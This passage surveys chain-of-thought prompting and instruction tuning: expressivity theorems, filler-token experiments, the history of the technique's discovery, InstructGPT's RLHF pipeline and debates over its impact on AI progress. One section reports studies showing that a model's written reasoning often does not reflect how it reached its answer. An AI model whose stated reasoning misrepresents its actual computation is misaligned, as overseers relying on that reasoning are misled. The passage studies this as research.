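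How much power this adds depends on the number of written steps compared with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved several of the main results, and Kolaitis and Sengupta bring them together with later ones:

| Written steps | Problems a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input |
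| About log n | Still only those in TC⁰ |
| About n | All those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one pass over the input; none that need much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time (the class P) |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The results assume slightly different idealised transformers. The advantage of writing steps depends on TC⁰ being smaller than the classes below it in the table, which is widely believed but unproven.

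A machine with a fixed number of states can keep track of five objects while someone shuffles them, but the problem probably lies outside TC⁰. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on it from scratch. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one position in five. A second group, which wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle, could solve it. This group's training data contained all the intermediate arrangements, so it might have succeeded because it had more to learn from. To test this, the researchers trained a third group to predict those arrangements without ever reading them back in, and this group failed too.

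These theorems describe what a network could compute on ever longer inputs with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training finds such a setting, and they imply little about short problems. The juggler problem has only two steps, and a network with dozens of layers has enough layers for that. For problems of that size, greater reliability at each step is probably the better explanation. The limit on serial computation matters more as problems get longer.

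### Extra tokens without reasoning

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from extra computation alone by having models write a row of dots before the answer, with as many dots as the equation had characters. Scores stayed about the same as with the plain prompt. The theory of Li and colleagues explains this, since a dot carries no intermediate result back to the bottom layer and so doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent operations.

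In two other variants, the models wrote only an equation before the answer, or gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Writing only the equation barely improved GSM8K scores, but it helped on one- and two-step problems, where the equation follows directly from the question. Giving the reasoning after the answer did no better than the plain prompt. Those examples contained the same reasoning as the chain-of-thought examples in a different order, so the gain cannot come merely from the examples helping the model access relevant knowledge.

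The result with the dots no longer holds for all models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, and it got 45% right. With the numbers from 1 to 300 inserted between the problem and the answer, it got 51%. Lorem ipsum worked as well as counting, and so did repeating the problem five times. Apparently the model uses the extra positions for parallel work. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to show a measurable benefit, so the effect had existed for well over a year before Greenblatt described it.

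With up to 12,000 tokens of actual reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems. Filler closed only about an eighth of the gap, and counting to 3,000 did no better than counting to 300. The content of the model's output therefore still matters far more than the number of tokens.

Written steps also help when a multiple-choice question comes before the passage it refers to. Each token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model processes the options without having seen the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) measured the effect on Google's Gemini 3 Flash with its built-in reasoning off. Accuracy was 87.4% when the passage came first and 75.5% when it came last. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference from about 12 points to 2, presumably because the written steps come last and can draw on the whole prompt.

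### Why models did not do this by themselves

Gwern speculates that base models leave out intermediate steps, even though including them makes the models much more accurate, because they imitate their training text, and people rarely write down every step. A question is usually followed by an answer, so the most likely continuation is an answer, and the model guesses if it cannot compute the right one in a single pass. Pre-training does not reward intermediate steps that would make a later token easier to get right.

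The prompts of the time made this worse. Standard benchmarks used prompts that ended in "The answer is", which left no room for working, and examples that contained only answers, which taught the model to reply in the same way.

Newer models behave differently because developers have trained them on worked solutions. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open models GSM8K problems without saying whether to show their working. Almost all the replies were longer than a few words. Even when the models were told not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of their replies were long. Not every long reply contains reasoning. In a sample of long replies to GSM8K prompts that asked for only the answer, 63% included at least one real step towards the solution.

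### Whether the text describes the computation

A chain of thought may not describe how the model got its answer, even though it reads as if it does. The model produces it by predicting tokens, as it does with any other text, and much of the computation behind each token never appears in words.

In an early check, Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but two. But a model can write sound reasoning and still give the same answer without it. To find out whether the reasoning affects the answer, researchers have to change or remove it and see if the answer changes.

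Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several such experiments on reasoning models. In one from 2025, 30% to 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati thinks the text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes a separate set of critical results from Apple, which he attributes to a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Outsiders can't easily tell how far these findings apply to the newest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning.

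How much the written reasoning matters probably depends on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, after each step of a small reasoning model's chain of thought, how likely the model was to end up with the right answer. On ordinary questions, at least one step usually changed that probability by 10 percentage points or more. When the prompt contained a cue to the answer, the model still wrote out steps, but the probability typically stayed flat throughout. This fits the theory of serial computation. A model doesn't need the text if it can reach the answer in one pass, but when a problem takes more dependent steps than the network has layers for, some of the work has to pass through the written tokens, though a person may not be able to read it there.

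### What the prompt still adds

Later surveys confirmed the pattern in the 2022 results. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2025 conference paper, combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped greatly with mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On the general knowledge test MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

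The instruction to think step by step has become nearly useless for models already trained to reason. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times per prompt. Compared with a request to answer directly, "Think step by step" improved OpenAI's o3-mini by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, but made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.3% worse. Replies took 20% to 80% longer. The comparison measures the effect of the instruction and shows little about the value of reasoning, since o3-mini and o4-mini reason before they reply under either prompt.

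Models without built-in reasoning gained more, up to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but some became less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. The advantage was even smaller when compared with the models' default behaviour, because many of them already wrote out some reasoning unless told not to.

That habit also distorts the measurements. The gain from chain of thought is measured against a direct answer, but Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer too. They therefore measured the baseline twice, once by asking for the final answer alone and once by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after 16 tokens, which left no room for working.

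Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from China, was the most accurate of the 36 models tested, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, "Let's think step by step" raised its score by 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to answer immediately. When asked for the answer alone, it had still written long replies to 79% of the questions. In about a fifth of all pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model gained more. On HotpotQA, the median gain was 0.7 points.

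The original 2022 result probably doesn't have this problem, because Wei and colleagues gave their baseline models eight examples that showed answers without reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 44% to 4%.

Written reasoning still makes a large difference on mathematics, but instructing a model to produce it adds little. This is because fine-tuning for chain of thought has made the method work in ever smaller models, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and the newest models reason by default. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

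## Did chain-of-thought prompting wait for an idea or for larger models?

GPT-3 could already reason in steps with the right prompt in the summer of 2020, but most researchers learned of the method only when Wei and colleagues released their paper in January 2022. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and Wei's (it is closer to 20) and concludes that developers may have no reliable way to find out what a model can do before they release it. Several people had the idea well before January 2022, some of them before GPT-3 existed, so the delay doesn't seem to be due only to a missing idea, even though the method took almost no effort to try.

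### Who had the idea, and when

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) published about 100,000 algebra questions, each with five possible answers and a solution written out in words. They trained a neural network to write such a solution before choosing an answer. It chose correctly about 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The network was tiny by later standards and had no general pre-training on text, so it had to learn both English and algebra from these problems.

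Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent RLHF, came to a similar idea through work on AI safety. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) cites a 2016 proposal, ALBA, in which models trained on human feedback would solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and splitting up tasks. No language model at the time was good enough to test it.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and began giving selected users access to the model in June. In July more people could reach it through the "Dragon" setting of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong when users asked for the answer, but it could often solve them if the user set up a fictional dialogue and coaxed a character through the problem step by step. *NN Inner Monologue* dates this discovery to July. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the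 trick widely, and Gwern publicised it as something GPT-2 could not do. A bibliography by Gwern also lists a user who found that it helped to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists an April 2026 Atlantic article by Reisner under the title "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". "Invented" is too strong, given the work of 2016 and 2017. The players on 4chan, a message board, were probably not the only discoverers either, since *NN Inner Monologue* also credits people who used GPT-3 directly through OpenAI.

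Another early experiment, posted on a different forum as *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, shows how much of the work the user had to do. The aim was to have GPT-3 add up a list of numbers recursively, by adding the first number to the sum of the rest. The user first asked GPT-3, inside AI Dungeon, to describe a two-step method. GPT-3 explained the first step badly but recovered after another prompt. The user then ran two separate conversations, one to return the first item of the list and one to keep the running total. GPT-3 could do small additions but struggled with large ones, and a complete run took two retries.

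The author thought any patient person could reproduce this in an hour, but admitted to almost quitting several times while looking for prompts that worked. A reader who pasted in the opening question got a muddled reply, and found that GPT-3 became more confused as the conversation went on. Another reader warned that the examples most likely to spread would be those where it was hardest to see how much the human was contributing.

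Researchers returned to the idea in late 2021, this time by training models on written steps. In October, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, a set of problems and solutions they had paid people to write. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to write out a solution before the answer. A month later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues released *Show Your Work*, for which they trained models to use a "scratchpad" for long addition and for predicting the output of computer programs. According to Gwern, EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, had also rediscovered the trick by then. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues showed on standard benchmarks that a large enough model needed no extra training, only eight worked solutions in its prompt.

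### A threshold near 100 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues reported that the method helped only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often scored lower than they did with a plain prompt. Gwern puts the threshold above 80 billion. These are the GSM8K scores of two families of Google models:

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with worked solutions |
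|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The usual threshold of 100 billion parameters for chain-of-thought prompting doesn't fit PaLM, whose 62-billion-parameter version tripled its score when shown worked solutions. With them, it also scored twice as high as LaMDA-137B, which is more than twice its size. Something other than size must have mattered, possibly the text Google trained each family on.

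Training compute may be a better guide than the number of parameters. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, PaLM-62B took

6 × (62 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations

and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. On this measure GPT-3 was already at a level where another model benefited a great deal. More direct evidence comes from Kojima and colleagues, who also tried "Let's think step by step" on the original GPT-3 family. The small versions gained little or nothing. The 175-billion version clearly improved, though it still scored far below the 2022 model that had since learned to follow instructions. So the AI Dungeon players of July 2020 had a model on which the method worked, but not dependably.

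Why would a small model do worse when it writes out its steps? Gwern's explanation is that small models don't grasp from the prompt what they are supposed to do, and also make too many mistakes at each step. The second part follows from the multiplication of errors. At a success rate of p per step, writing out n steps beats an immediate answer that is right with probability d only if

pⁿ > d

Suppose a problem has four steps and d, the accuracy of answering at once, is 8%. A model that gets half of its single steps right will finish correctly 6% of the time, so it would do slightly better to answer at once. At 70% per step it succeeds 24% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 66% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability on whole problems. Larger models are one way to make single steps more reliable, and other ways of doing so will lower the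 model size at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to help.

### Small models trained on worked solutions

Three months before the paper by Wei and colleagues, Cobbe and colleagues had already found another way to improve a model's answers with written steps. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on GSM8K. It solved 5.2% of the test problems when trained to give only the final answer, and 20.6% when trained to write the solution first. Written steps thus roughly quadrupled the score of a model less than a tenth of the supposed threshold size.

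*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) used solutions written by PaLM-540B instead of by people. Fine-tuning the 11-billion-parameter T5 model on these solutions raised its GSM8K score from 8% to 22%.

The model size needed for chain-of-thought reasoning has fallen much further since. In January 2025 DeepSeek took a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical version of Qwen2.5, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with its R1 model. The resulting model solved 28.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3%.

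The 29 worked solutions that brought out reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did little for smaller models in the same family. Taken together with the 800,000 examples, this suggests that a large model mostly needs to learn that it should write out the steps, while a small one has to learn how to carry them out. In Li and Liu's terms, the same training text would then elicit an ability in the large model and come closer to creating it in the small one.

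The 2022 size threshold therefore applied to prompting models whose training text happened to contain few worked solutions. It shows little about how small a model can be and still reason in steps. OpenAI could probably have trained a small model to do so in 2020, since it had models of the right size and could have paid people to write solutions, as it did in 2021. That would have required a project with a budget, whereas prompting required only a large enough model. Most of the later training data also depended on large models, which generated it.

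### Why the trick stayed among enthusiasts

Christiano doubts that chain of thought depended on any one person's insight. By this account, people outside OpenAI discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and people inside had discussed it before they trained the model. Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time and was in a position to know, but offers no documents for the internal discussions. The claim also supports the essay's larger argument that sharing information about what models can do speeds up AI less than many people fear. Surviving examples from users are consistent with the account of discoveries outside OpenAI.

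Christiano says the method did not spread because access to GPT-3 was limited and the method did not yet work very well.

Limited access to large models was a real obstacle. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021. From June 2021, anyone could download GPT-J, but it has only 6 billion parameters, and worked solutions in its prompt would probably have lowered its score. Google's researchers had large enough models, but outsiders could not use them. AI Dungeon's subscribers could use GPT-3, but only through a game, which made it hard to run hundreds of test questions under the same conditions.

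Access can't explain the whole delay, because plenty of people got through the waiting list. Any of them could have compared worked solutions with a plain prompt on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems from 2015. At about a thousand tokens per problem and OpenAI's price of 6 cents per thousand tokens, each of the two runs would have cost around $36. Kojima and colleagues' later results with the original GPT-3 suggest that the difference would have been obvious.

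So people discovered the trick within weeks of the first suitable model, but its demonstration was up to 18 months late. For most of that time, both the idea and a suitable model existed, but nobody with access thought the trick worth measuring. Enthusiasts posted transcripts, which were much easier to dismiss than a table of benchmark scores because readers couldn't tell how many failures had been left out or how much of the answer the prompts gave away.

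Researchers adopted chain-of-thought prompting quickly once the scores were public. Gwern's directory lists more than 30 works from 2022, although some are only loosely related. By 2023, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, it was standard to train models on other models' step-by-step reasoning. Better models also helped adoption. The instruction-trained GPT-3 of 2022 gained far more from the method than the 2020 model would have, so an earlier demonstration would have shown a smaller improvement.

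### What the delay cost

People who worry about AI risk have argued over whether the late demonstration held back AI as a whole, because the answer bears on how much harm publishing a trick can do. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) urges safety researchers not to advance capabilities, and uses chain of thought as an example. It says the technique took "a few years" to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, that laboratories then fine-tuned their models on it with significant gains, and that the gap "drastically slowed down progress". "A few years" is an exaggeration, since July 2020 to January 2022 is only 18 months.

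Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked what justified the word "drastically". Another critic thought the delay had made almost no difference, because chain of thought caught on when models became capable enough to use it. The critic said that laboratories had discussed the idea many times and that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try it. The critic also doubted that fine-tuning on such reasoning had contributed much by early 2023, and named ChatGPT and the programming systems Codex and AlphaCode as advances that did not rely on it.

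Conjecture replied that it had heard the AI Dungeon story from several sources. It argued that chain-of-thought prompting had made models more capable, with PaLM as the main example, and more impressive to outsiders. This attracted customers and investment sooner, which gave the money longer to compound.

PaLM is a weak example, because the gains Wei and colleagues measured came from prompts, without fine-tuning. But later events have supported Conjecture's view of the technique's importance. Reasoning models became the main line of progress after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

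The same date makes it less likely that the early delay mattered much. Chain of thought was well known in the field for more than two and a half years between the paper by Wei and colleagues and o1. Something else must have held reasoning models back, perhaps the strength of the base models or the difficulty of getting reinforcement learning to work on them. Knowing about chain of thought eighteen months earlier might have brought reasoning models forward only a little.

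The two sides also disagreed about compounding. Conjecture drew progress as an exponential curve and argued that a small push early on has large effects later. Shah replied that an exponential does not behave like that. If capability C grows in proportion to itself, then

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀ · e^(kt)

If a technique multiplies capability by m, capability after adoption is m · C₀ · e^(kt), which does not depend on the adoption date. A world that adopted chain of thought in July 2020 would therefore lead one that adopted it in January 2022 for only 18 months, after which the two would be equally capable. Shah argued that, on this model, the way to measure an acceleration is to ask how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, with nothing added for compounding.

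A delay has a lasting effect only if earlier adoption would have changed the growth rate k, which more investment could do. Conjecture's argument therefore depends on how much investment an earlier demonstration would have attracted, and Conjecture gave no estimate of this. Investment surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but people took to ChatGPT mainly because it responded sensibly to ordinary requests. Better scores on school arithmetic in 2020 seem unlikely to have set off a comparable surge.

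## Instruction following: InstructGPT and the dispute over its effects

ChatGPT responded sensibly to ordinary requests because OpenAI had trained the model behind it to follow instructions. The GPT-3 of 2020 often didn't follow them. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that if a user asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Like any base model, it was continuing the text instead of answering the request.

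*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples. One prompt was a request in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 responded with three more story requests. Another was a question about the purpose of a list in a short program, and GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. But GPT-3 did answer the question about the program in roughly half of all attempts, so the difficulty was getting an answer reliably.

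### Three stages of training

Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
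3. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the team trained it by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers it is 73%. A 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Rankings provide these choices efficiently, since one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

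For each prompt x and answer y, the third stage then tries to maximise

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the first-stage model gave to it. The second term is the penalty for drift also found in Li and Liu's formula. Here it keeps the model being trained from producing odd text that the reward model overrates.

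Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), and the full InstructGPT took 60. GPT-3's pre-training had taken 3,640, so the full procedure added about 1.6%. That is several times the 0.3% that Davidson and colleagues listed, but still small. Ouyang and colleagues report that the whole project, including data collection and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3.

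OpenAI's customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly, so for the first version of InstructGPT the contractors had to write the prompts as well. OpenAI put an early version online in January 2021 and collected most of its later prompts from people who tried it.

### What improved and what did not

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Two of the researchers also held a competition, each spending an hour looking for the prompt that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the winning prompt in 71% of comparisons.

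InstructGPT also invented information less often than GPT-3, in 21% of answers compared with 41%, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied.

The people who judged the answers came mostly from the team that had produced the training data. This seems to have mattered little, because contractors who had produced none of it had about the same preferences. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

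After reinforcement learning, however, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" because training the model to do what users want made it worse at other tasks. They reduced the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third stage. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind on the other three. Estimates of InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain range from nothing to over 3,900 because its results differ between preferences and benchmarks.

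InstructGPT followed instructions about offensive language literally. When a prompt asked for a respectful answer, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

### Was the ability already there?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The stated reason is that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, too little to teach the model much. This makes elicitation likely but doesn't prove it, because, as Li and Liu point out, good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

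Later researchers tested the idea with much less training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from forums and how-to sites, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems, and rated LIMA equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4.

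Zhou and colleagues included no conversations in the 1,000 examples, and when the model was tested on conversations, it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 sample dialogues and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse, so it had probably learned most of this ability from its original training text. Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with users.

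Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, removed the training altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample answers in front of the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and accuracy, and ChatGPT graded their safety. The averages were:

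| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (with RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised only) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (with RLHF) |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt did slightly better than the developers' own fine-tuning. It probably would not have done so in 2020. GPT-3 performed well below InstructGPT even with the prompt that won OpenAI's competition, perhaps because it was a weaker base model. Lin and colleagues also had an advantage that nobody had in 2020, because they could model their sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and similar systems. Their prompt required no additional training, but its design drew partly on models already trained with human feedback.

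Lin and colleagues also compared models token by token. They had a fine-tuned Llama-2 model write an answer, and at each position checked which token the base model would have chosen next. The two models agreed at 77.7% of positions, and at 92.2% the fine-tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three. Most of the remaining differences were words of style or caution, such as "However" or "sorry", and they were more common near the start of the answer.

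This comparison overstates how well the base model does on its own, because at every position the base model was given everything the fine-tuned model had written so far. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the base model is much more likely to continue with an answer. A few early tokens can determine whether the rest is an answer, a refusal or another question. So the small number of changed tokens shows that the knowledge was in the base model, but not that the change was minor for users.

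#### The critics

Human preferences may exaggerate how much a model has improved. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general knowledge, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. In one example, the imitation model explained a point about reinforcement learning in the same confident, well-organised style as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong.

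This supports the view that such training mostly brings out abilities the model already has and adds little. It also weakens the evidence from studies that rely on human preferences, including LIMA and InstructGPT, because a rater who misses factual errors will overrate a model that has learned only the style. InstructGPT is somewhat less exposed to this problem, since contractors also counted invented facts and found fewer of them.

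The hypothesis fits some abilities better than others. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 synthetic questions resembling those in one factual test, the score on that test improved greatly. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 examples of mathematics, or of questions that require combining several facts, improved those skills far more than fine-tuning it on LIMA's 1,000 general examples. If fine-tuning taught a model only how to talk to users, both kinds of examples should have helped about equally.

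Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using "knowledge" and "capability" in different senses. They replace both words with a length. Given a model with weights θ, a task T and a target score δ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

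The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and all of these count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that access to a pre-trained model makes C small for many tasks that would otherwise be hard. Nobody can calculate C exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit.

A program of 4,358 bits, about half a page of notes, raised the 32-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. The three base models in the study had scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. The team measured instruction following with IFEval, which tests requests that software can check, such as a word limit. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score of 68.5%. With random weights instead of pre-trained ones, no program they tried scored above 26.6%.

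The team then repeated the test on the version of Olmo 3 that its developers had already post-trained. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference, so post-training had already done most of what the long programs did. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, post-training also raised the best reachable score on IFEval from 49.6% to 70.5%, so it seems to have done more than make existing capabilities easier to access. But the developers of both models had included training material for these tests in post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

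Together, these studies are good evidence that ordinary instruction following is mostly elicitation, especially in strong base models. The evidence is weaker for skills such as mathematics, where the content of the examples matters and adding more examples keeps helping. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this, and leave open how short a program must be for the change to count as superficial.

### Where the method came from

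The researchers who developed RLHF for language models were trying to solve a safety problem. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) describes the plan. The simplest way to align an AI system is to train it to take actions that people rate highly. Christiano expected this to fail eventually, because people cannot reliably judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions. The intended remedies, such as having AI systems help people judge, also involve learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers Christiano spoke to thought such learning was impractical, so the first job was to show that it worked.

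At OpenAI, Christiano first considered simulating human feedback with a computer, but Dario Amodei, then his manager and later head of Anthropic, argued for collecting it from real people. The team's 2017 paper applied human feedback to simulated robots and Atari games. A prototype with language models that year, before the transformer was invented, did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team that completed its first language-model project in 2019. A paper on summarising text followed in 2020, and Ryan Lowe then led the work to turn the method into a product. OpenAI called InstructGPT the first application of its alignment research to a product.

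The idea therefore came several years before there was a model good enough to apply it to. OpenAI let customers try the first InstructGPT about eight months after the GPT-3 paper of May 2020. Researchers took longer to test chain-of-thought prompting systematically.

Other researchers worked on instruction following to improve capability. In autumn 2021, Google's FLAN and T0, a project by a large group of outside researchers, each fine-tuned models on existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, and the models got better at tasks they had not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. The public collections lean towards tasks with answers that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. These made up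 about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

By late 2021, at least two other groups were teaching models to follow instructions, using a cheaper method that worked less well for customers. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work outside OpenAI that used human feedback as a reward for translation, dialogue and story generation.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

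Christiano published the defence of RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, and wrote that the technique was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". The argument was that imitating good answers worked nearly as well and that others would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that the work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

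A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver, apparently Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong, was baffled by this. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He therefore credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

To defend the $10 billion, Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how well products did:

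0.5 × 0.5 × ($200 billion to $500 billion) = $50 billion to $125 billion

ChatGPT would then need to account for between 8% and 20% of that, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano had objected that if one product mattered this much, the combined effects of all the other influences on investment would far exceed the actual variation. A later reply in the thread corrected the mathematics. The variances of independent causes add up, so their typical combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by about $10 billion produce a typical swing of √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, which leaves room for many $10 billion effects.

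Christiano was willing to accept the figure of $10 billion because it was only 2% to 5% of total investment, but he and Habryka still disagreed about the money's effect. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT shortened the time until very advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he assumed that this money went more directly into advanced AI than most investment did and so had three to five times the effect. Both described their figures as guesses.

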